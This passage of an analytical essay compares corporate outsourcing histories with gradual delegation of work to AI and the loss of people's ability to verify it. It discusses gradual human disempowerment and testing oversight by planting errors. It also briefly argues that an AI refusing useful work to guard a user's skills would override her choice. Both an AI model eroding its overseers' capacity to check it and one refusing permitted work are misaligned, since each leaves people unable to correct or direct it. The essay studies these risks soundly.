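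AccComp, the Finnish accounting firm, had software that really did reduce the work, so accurate accounts would not have saved it. Nobody gave enough weight to the chance that the accountants would one day have to work without the software. The engine maker that lost its ability to integrate gearboxes also underestimated its future need for that ability, because gearboxes had hardly changed for twenty years. Fiat's managers made a similar error when they assumed that their engineers could keep integrating components they no longer designed.

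Managers may also understand the risk and still take the step because of how the company rewards them. If trouble has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, a manager who moves on after three years has only about a 14 percent chance of facing it. If the company pays a bonus for return on net assets, selling the factory raises the manager's pay right away. This explanation is plausible at any large company but hard to prove. The clearest sign of it is Fiat's purchasing department, whose job was to lower prices and which had more say than the engineers. The histories of Dell, Boeing and Fiat don't show that anyone foresaw the damage and went ahead for personal gain.

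A company that is deliberately leaving a business may not be making a mistake when it dismisses its engineers. If it will stop selling the product in two years, it has little future need for them, and dismissing them saves money. National Union's treatment of Emerson and Sony's sale of its television business both look like deliberate exits. A deliberate exit can't explain what happened at Fiat or on the 787, because Fiat and Boeing meant to go on developing cars and aircraft.

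These explanations call for different remedies. Better accounting can correct miscounted costs but doesn't change the incentives of a manager who profits from the mistake, and a company that wants to leave a business needs no remedy. Several explanations can apply to the same case. On the 787, Boeing underestimated the cost of managing its suppliers, gave too little weight to the knowledge it would need, and was reluctant to invest its own money.

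### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who ends up badly off even though he seems to have a good reason for every step. The man wears a device that gives him an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers the next one. As White (2017) describes it, by setting 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to turn the device off.

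He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences form a loop, so he cannot rank the settings from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats this as one of several ways in which choices that each seem sensible can together lead to a bad result.

Hollowing out looks similar to Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, but a manager who relies on misleading accounts loses $10 at every step and would stop if he knew, whereas the self-torturer really does receive his $10,000. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* quotes Quinn as saying that the self-torturer also has a period each week to try out the different settings. He therefore knows what lies ahead, unlike a company that undervalues a future need. Quinn's puzzle also concerns only one person, so it differs from cases where a manager gains at the company's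 expense and the two parties want different things. Finally, a company that leaves a business on purpose may end up exactly where it wanted to be.

None of the documented cases therefore fully matches the self-torturer's structure. Christensen's version of Dell comes close, because every step raises profit and the last one leaves Dell with only a brand. But the real Dell stayed in business, and it isn't clear that it would have done better by refusing to outsource. Among the better-documented cases, AccComp's accountants come closest. Each time they left a report unchecked, they saved some effort and lost no noticeable skill, though they apparently didn't foresee where this would lead.

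The encyclopedia discusses Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's point that someone can write a good book without working on any particular afternoon, but not if they take every afternoon off. Similarly, AccComp's accountants could keep their skill without checking any particular report by hand, as long as they checked enough of them.

Some philosophers deny that the self-torturer should prefer every next setting, and Budolfson sets out their reply in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (2024). They argue that each extra $10,000 is worth less to the self-torturer than the one before, so at some point it doesn't make up for the added pain, even if he can't tell exactly where. Budolfson advises continuing until you can tell that you have gone too far, and then stopping.

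That is good advice when going slightly too far does little harm. Budolfson compares this situation to a game in which each day before a secret stopping point pays $10,000 and each day after it costs $100. A company that outsources one task too many could lose far more, and it may already have lost the people who would have noticed the mistake.

The philosopher Michael Bratman recommends making a plan and sticking to it, taking into account what you would later regret. Hart-Smith similarly wanted companies to decide the minimum production they must keep and never go below it, even if other work earned a higher margin. But Fiat also had a plan, and its target of outsourcing 85 percent turned out to be the problem.

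### The cases side by side

| Case | Small steps or one act | Ability lost | How people noticed | Did a rival arise? | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emerson Radio (after 1973)** | Small steps | Little shown; it had no television design to lose | No clear sign before bankruptcy, which had other causes | Goldstar, later LG, built its own brand | No recovery; it licensed its name |
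| **Philips** | Product by product, then a sale | Unclear | No clear sign | Some suppliers were already rivals | No return to televisions |
| **Sony televisions** | Plant sales, then one large deal in 2026 | Some manufacturing; loss of design not shown | A heavy loss in 2003, which is weak evidence | TCL was already a rival | Unknown; some production returned |
| **Dell laptops** | Small steps over about a decade | Much of design | Suppliers took over early work on new chips | Asus, though perhaps not because of Dell | No known attempt |
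| **Motorola phones** | A growing share | None shown | BenQ launched its own phones | BenQ, briefly | A change of supplier |
| **Douglas DC-10** | One large programme | Ability to make design changes cheaply | Costly changes to later models | No | Unknown |
| **Boeing 787** | A jump after decades of smaller steps | Oversight, and a chance to learn | Parts didn't fit and deliveries ran over three years late | No | $12–18 billion in estimated extra costs, including more than repairs to lost skills |
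| **Boeing's Wichita plant** | One sale | Direct control of 737 fuselages | Defects in 2023 | No | About $8.3 billion, including debt |
| **Fiat** | A planned change over about a decade | Component design and efficient integration | Late, expensive projects | No | Unpublished; several years of rebuilding |
| **Railtrack** | One political act | Oversight, which it never fully had | A fatal derailment, then widespread speed limits | No | About 16,000 people transferred; cost unclear |
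| **Toyota** | Part by part | None shown; it lacked some electronics skill | Electronics became more important | No | Investment in its own skills |
| **Engine maker with failed gearbox** | Gradual | Integration of gearboxes | Bearings failed in service | No | Unknown |
| **Apple** | Closed or sold most factories within a few years | None shown; it lacked modem skill | Dependence on Qualcomm | Chinese phone makers used some of the same suppliers | $1 billion for Intel's business, plus years of work |
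| **AccComp** | One purchase, then years of unchecked reports | Fixed-asset accounting | The firm removed the software | No, but the software's maker gained bargaining power | About two years of relearning, plus consultants |
| **Polish endoscopy clinics** | One introduction of AI | Possibly attention during unassisted examinations | Researchers compared detection rates | No | Unknown |
| **Programmers using AI** | Small steps since 2021 | Not established among experienced teams | No adequate test yet | AI suppliers compete with some customers, such as Cursor | Unknown |

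Outsourcing in small steps is less common in these cases than in Christensen's story. Railtrack began with its maintenance already outsourced, Fiat followed a plan, and Boeing outsourced much more of the 787 than of its earlier planes. A supplier's success is also weak evidence of how much skill its customer has lost. Fiat and AccComp lost skills without gaining a rival, while Motorola gained a rival but could still design most of its own phones.

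The figures for recovery aren't directly comparable, because some are purchase prices and others are the time people spent learning. Even so, recovery was faster when other firms still employed people who could do the work, as at Network Rail, than when a company's own staff had to relearn it, as at AccComp.

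## How far the cases apply to stepwise delegation to AI

A company that gives work to AI may not be able to take it back as Network Rail and Boeing did, because its competitors may have delegated the same work too, leaving nobody to hire who can do it. In other ways, AI could be safer than a supplier. These differences matter most in stepwise delegation, where a principal (the person or organisation that delegates) hands over work or decisions in small steps and judges each step on its own.

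### Who has compared AI with outsourcing

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) argues that ordinary management advice covers much of the problem. He thinks the resistance to AI agents looks a lot like a moral panic, since managers have always delegated and companies have always outsourced. A company that outsources sensibly keeps enough expertise to specify the work, integrate the result, assess its quality and replace the supplier. Spinellis uses the Boeing 787 to show what can happen when a company doesn't, and he wants companies to keep the same kind of expertise when they delegate to AI.

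His other example is Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995. One of its traders, Nick Leeson, effectively controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it, so he could hide his losses. Leeson was an employee, so this wasn't outsourcing. But a company would take a similar risk if one AI both did the work and produced the records people use to judge it.

Spinellis also sees differences. An AI agent can turn a small misunderstanding into thousands of consistent errors. Managers have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in people, but not fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise. An agent also doesn't normally grow into a role the company will need later, as a junior employee might. He would therefore delegate tasks that are limited, reversible and can be checked objectively, but not important work whose quality nobody in the organisation can assess.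 A company that follows this rule could still get into trouble, because the people who can assess a task today may lose that ability after the company delegates it.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, recalled in June 2026 how "entire industrial economies were hollowed out by outsourcing" and asked companies not to repeat this with AI, according to the Free Press Journal. He worried that a few AI developers would capture most of the value that other companies create. He proposed that each company own what he called a learning loop, which includes its data, its tests and its records of which AI answers worked, so that it could switch AI models.

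Javaid Sofi (2026), writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, agrees that companies should be able to switch models, but points out that Microsoft would profit from this advice. If models become cheap and interchangeable, more of the money goes to the cloud services that run them, and Microsoft is the second-largest seller of those. Sofi also questions the history, citing a study which found that Apple received 42 percent of the price of an iPhone 7 even though it had outsourced the assembly, while Chinese labour received about 1 percent.

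Nadella and Sofi are arguing about who gets the money, which is a separate question from who still understands the work. A company could own excellent records of which answers worked but employ nobody who can explain why.

Rohde is closer to the subject of hollowing out. He says managers can count the savings from a hiring freeze this quarter, but can't easily trace a shortage of experienced staff five years later to any one decision. He also cites the trouble US federal agencies have in finding people who can maintain old systems written in languages such as COBOL. That shortage arose because too few people learned the work, not because AI took it over, which suggests that a whole industry can run short of a skill it still needs.

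Rohde takes seriously the contrary evidence from DORA, a research programme on software teams. It found that AI amplifies what a team already does, so well-run teams may benefit while badly run ones get into trouble faster. He concludes that the risk comes mostly from using AI to replace people and their training rather than to help them.

### Institutions that need people

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over their institutions through many small replacements of human work by AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, developed the idea as an alternative to stories in which an AI suddenly seizes power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems needed people to function. For example, a government that depends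 on its citizens' labour and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If machines outcompete people at nearly every job, that reason weakens. Elections and ownership could continue while institutions responded less and less to what people want.

Losing influence differs from hollowing out, because people can lose influence without losing any skill. The people who lost their jobs at Emerson in 1970 still knew how to make televisions but lost their bargaining power because the company no longer needed them. The company histories are therefore better evidence about how skills fade than about what institutions do when they stop needing people.

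Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the paper's co-author David Duvenaud for a podcast, raised the objection that if people own the AI systems, they should receive the income the systems produce. As Wiblin presents it, Duvenaud's view is that competition pushes everyone to hand over more to AI, and even an AI perfectly aligned with its owner would not protect its owner from that pressure. Ownership addresses the worry about income better than the worry about influence, and it protects only people who own something.

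Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely, leave out resistance. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise, and come into conflict over it, so the trend may branch or reverse. He borrows a metaphor from the historian of technology Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

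Railtrack's history partly supports Jedlička, since its successor took maintenance back from the contractors. But that reversal followed highly visible fatal accidents and depended on people who still knew the work. A slow loss of influence to AI might not cause such an accident until it was too late, if it caused one at all.

### A model that puts dates on the loss

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to calculate how long people in government would keep the ability to challenge an advanced AI's recommendations. The model multiplies this ability, called capacity, by a fraction each year:

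capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − *δD* − *α*)

Here *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI, *δ* is the yearly loss from delegating, and *α* is the additional yearly loss when people leave the capacity unused. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. An institution that delegated everything would lose 17 percent of its capacity a year, and half of it in less than four years. In the main scenario, recovery becomes unrealistic after 15 to 20 years. With other values for the two rates, this takes 8 to 50 years.

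Sahoo says the rates come from research on outsourcing, organisations and skill loss, but several of the cited works look unlikely to support them. Sahoo claims that complex skills decline by 10 to 20 percent a month without practice, citing *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, whose title suggests the opposite and which concerns a different kind of memory. Sahoo cites a paper on superintelligence and corporate capitalism for the capability that organisations lose when people change roles, and a paper on a reaction-time task for the decline of professional expertise. Sahoo also credits a 1989 book with tracking the privatisation of British prisons, although the first privately run prison in modern Britain opened in 1992.

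The arithmetic is wrong as well. A skill that shrinks by 10 percent a month has lost 72 percent after a year (1 − 0.9¹²), but Sahoo turns monthly losses of between 5 and 20 percent into yearly losses of 8 to 12 percent. In the model's historical test, on US federal spending, Sahoo puts spending on prevention at $150 billion in 2007 and calls this about 86 percent of the federal total, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year.

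Even with better sources, the equation would assume its conclusion, because it lets capacity shrink or stay the same but never grow. Any steady delegation therefore eventually brings capacity close to zero. The equation cannot represent what happened at AccComp, where accountants relearned their work. It illustrates Jedlička's complaint well, but its dates are not evidence of how fast people lose skills.

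### A purchasing manager and five small steps

A smaller, hypothetical example shows more clearly which skills are at risk. A purchasing manager at a pump manufacturer arranges about 200 contracts a year for castings, bearings and seals. An AI system first drafts her documents, which saves her hours each week. It does this well, so she lets it shortlist suppliers, then negotiate, then sign, and finally set the policy for all purchases. The right-hand column of the table gives the skills' numbers on Fine and Whitney's ladder.

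| What the AI takes over | What the manager still does | Skills at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafting** specifications and contracts | Reads and edits every draft | Writing a competent specification (2) |
| **Shortlisting** three suppliers | Chooses among the three | Identifying qualified bidders (1) and part of evaluating bids (3) |
| **Negotiating** price and terms | Approves the final terms | Improving a bid (5) and more of evaluating bids (3) |
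| **Signing** contracts below a spending limit | Reads a monthly summary | The rest of evaluating bids (3), and verifying deliveries (4) if nobody else knows the terms |
| **Setting policy** on price, quality and risk | Sees whether the company met the AI's targets | All of skills 1 to 5, and deciding what the company should want |

The purchasing manager gives up skills in the reverse of the order usually seen in manufacturing. A manufacturer typically stops making the item first, which is the last skill on the ladder, and may keep the early skills for years. She starts by giving up the early skills, which every buyer needs. The later ones, such as giving a supplier technical help, belong mostly to the company's engineers, who might notice a bad casting even if she no longer could, as long as they haven't delegated their own work.

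Drafting looks like the safest step because she still reads everything. Her experience protects her for a while, since she has written hundreds of specifications and can see what a draft leaves out, but her successor may not be able to. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) makes this argument about junior lawyers, who learn how contracts work by drafting them, reading precedents and making mistakes. If an AI writes the drafts, the lawyers may never learn enough to check them.

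Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, provide a way to calculate what her checking is worth. Let *a* be the chance that the AI does a task correctly, *c* the chance that she catches an error, and *w* the chance that she gets the task right herself. She redoes any task in which she finds an error, so the chance of a good result is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w*

In an illustrative example, an AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and a worker 75 percent. If she catches 70 percent of the AI's errors, together they succeed 83 percent of the time. If she catches none, their success rate falls to 65 percent. She has to catch about 38 percent of the errors for them to do as well as she did alone.

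A worker might delegate to AI even if she can catch few or none of its errors. Huang and colleagues assume that workers care about their own effort as well as the result, and that their employer loses more than they do from a failure. In their example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. If she catches no errors, she does better for herself by delegating everything once the task would take more than 1.4 in effort, although her employer would prefer that she did it herself. Her best choice in the model is to delegate either everything or nothing, so a tiny change in ability can switch her from one to the other.

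The model covers one task at a time and leaves out skill loss. If a person's skills faded, the task would take her more effort each year, which could eventually lead her to delegate it.

Suppose a better AI gets 90 percent of the 200 contracts right. Without any checking, the company has 180 good contracts a year, compared with the 150 she would have produced alone. If she catches 70 percent of the errors, it has about 190. The company is right to use the AI, and even if she stops checking altogether, its results are still better than before. She also sees only 20 errors a year to practise on, instead of the 70 the weaker AI would make.

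The skills the manager has lost might matter only when errors are no longer scattered. If the AI decides, as a matter of policy, that one cheap foundry is reliable enough for every casting, a single mistake could affect most of the year's pumps. Chicago Booth, the business school, published a simple rule that people should delegate to AI only the tasks and skills they are willing to lose. The manager may be quite willing to lose drafting, but the rule doesn't help her find out whether she will also lose the ability to judge a draft.

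### How an AI differs from a supplier

Asus and BenQ wanted their own brands, so their interests eventually conflicted with their customers'. An AI that does what its principal intends has no such interest, which removes that danger. Delegating to it could still hollow out a firm, as outsourcing did at Fiat and AccComp without a rival supplier. The company that sells the AI may also have interests of its own, as Cursor discovered, and Spinellis warns that the vendor can change a model's price, availability or behaviour without telling its customers.

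AI can also explain its work and teach, at any hour and for little money, whereas Fiat had to write special contracts to get suppliers to teach its engineers. MIT Sloan notes that people can instruct systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to act as tutors that help with a problem without giving the answer. This could make delegation to AI safer than outsourcing if people use AI this way, but AccComp's accountants rarely opened their program's help function. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) proposes requiring some effort, such as comparing alternatives before accepting a recommendation. That would slow the purchasing manager down, and she might start clicking through the comparisons without considering them.

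An AI can do the checking too. If one AI catches 70 percent of the faults in a contract and an independent one catches 70 percent of the rest, only 9 percent remain. If both miss the same faults, 30 percent remain, and someone who sees two approvals may feel safer than before. Automated checks are most reliable for questions that need no judgement, such as whether a price matches the quotation. They reduce ordinary errors, but they also remove one of the last reasons for a person to look closely.

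The speed of delegation to AI is mostly a reason for more concern. Fiat and the computer brands moved design to suppliers over about a decade, while Anthropic reported a large shift of work to Claude within six months. A company that moves this fast has little time to find out which skills it will miss. But most of the people who used to do the work are still there and remember how to do it, so a company that acts early could keep them in practice at modest cost. The AI may also improve so quickly that the company never needs some of those skills again.

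### Getting the skill back when everyone has delegated

Network Rail, Boeing and Apple all got skills they lacked by taking on people who already had them. The purchasing manager's company could likewise hire an experienced buyer from a competitor, but this would not work if the competitors' buyers had also spent ten years reading monthly summaries.

New people might not replace experienced buyers either. Matt Beane, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, says AI speeds up senior engineers but can harm younger workers, who benefit from working alongside experts. The supply of experts would shrink gradually. If experienced buyers are spread evenly over a 40-year career and companies stop training new ones, half would still be working after 20 years, but many of them would not have negotiated a contract for a long time.

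AccComp is a more hopeful precedent because its own staff relearned the work, and a good AI tutor might have helped them do it faster. But they were relearning a well-defined accounting task, and negotiation depends more on experience that nobody wrote down.

A market can also cope with the failure of a single firm. When Emerson went bankrupt, people could still buy televisions, and the loss fell mainly on its owners, lenders and employees. A society has no competitor that can take over if its courts, ministries and hospitals all lose the ability to judge what their AI systems do. The same process is therefore more dangerous across a whole society, and the histories of individual firms can't show how it would end there.

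Societies, however, have more variety than firms. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so some may keep skills that others give up. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* adds that some people can keep the ability to work unaided while others raise objections or set goals. A country could manage with a few hospitals whose doctors regularly work without AI, as long as someone plans this and other hospitals can learn from them.

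### Whether one step is decisive

A warning about small steps is easier to act on when one step matters more than the rest. Some of the cases have such a step, such as the privatisation that created Railtrack or Boeing's decision to outsource detailed design on the 787, but others don't. The engine maker lost its ability to integrate gearboxes without any important change in how it bought them, and AccComp's accountants lost their skill gradually as reports went unchecked.

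In the purchasing example, letting the AI set policy is probably a more serious step than letting it sign. Signing allows the AI to commit the company's money, but the company can withdraw that authority in an afternoon. Restoring the manager's ability to choose a foundry would be harder. Once the AI sets policy, she measures its results against targets it chose instead of her own standard. By then, she may already have lost much of the experience she would need to object.

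### Whether anyone can see the ability to check disappear

If no single step is decisive, a principal could watch for the loss of its ability to verify. The loss is observable, since staff at the unnamed computer maker and a manager at Railtrack noticed it themselves. But the public learned of the Railtrack manager's admission only through the investigation of a fatal accident, and AccComp's managers discovered the loss only after they had removed the software.

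Sahoo suggests watching how often people challenge an AI's recommendations. Like Anthropic's figures on how often staff correct Claude, this measure can fall because people pay less attention or because the AI improves. A company can tell which is happening by planting errors. If it puts 20 known faults of similar difficulty into the AI's drafts each year and the number the manager catches falls from 14 to 6, a better AI can't be the reason. With only 20 faults, though, a fall from 14 to 11 could easily be luck. The company could also have the manager handle a few purchases from start to finish without AI.

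The test has to cover the final decision. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), on AI systems for financial research, warns that an AI can complete an intermediate step that people can check and still fail at the task. For example, an AI might quote the right paragraph of a company's report but make a recommendation that doesn't reflect it. The purchasing manager could confirm that the AI found a foundry's record of late deliveries and wrongly assume that it took the record into account.

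Someone can also fail the test for reasons other than delegation. The manager's successor, for example, may never have learned to judge a draft. Whatever the cause, nobody should hand over the next task assuming that someone who failed will catch the mistakes.

### What an AI could do when offered one more task

An AI system that is given one more harmless task is in roughly the position of the supplier in Christensen's story about Dell, where every offer made sense by itself. Unlike a supplier with plans for its own brand, an AI that serves its principal's interests has a reason to warn the principal, and it may have the evidence too. It could tell the purchasing manager that she has approved the last 80 drafts without a change, and ask whether she wants to write every tenth one herself. Before taking over the negotiations, it could ask who would notice if it negotiated badly and who could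 do the job if it became unavailable. It could also keep records that a person could learn from later, like the old client files that AccComp's accountants used.

The record gives an AI little reason to refuse the task. Most of the firms that outsourced a single part came to no harm, and an AI that turned down useful work to protect a person's skills would be making her decision for her. It would do better to tell her what she may lose and let her decide.

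None of the cases shows that such a warning would work. The manager may be busy and the AI may have been right 80 times in a row, so she could easily ignore it. The company that sells the AI also earns more if she delegates more, so it may not want its product to warn her.
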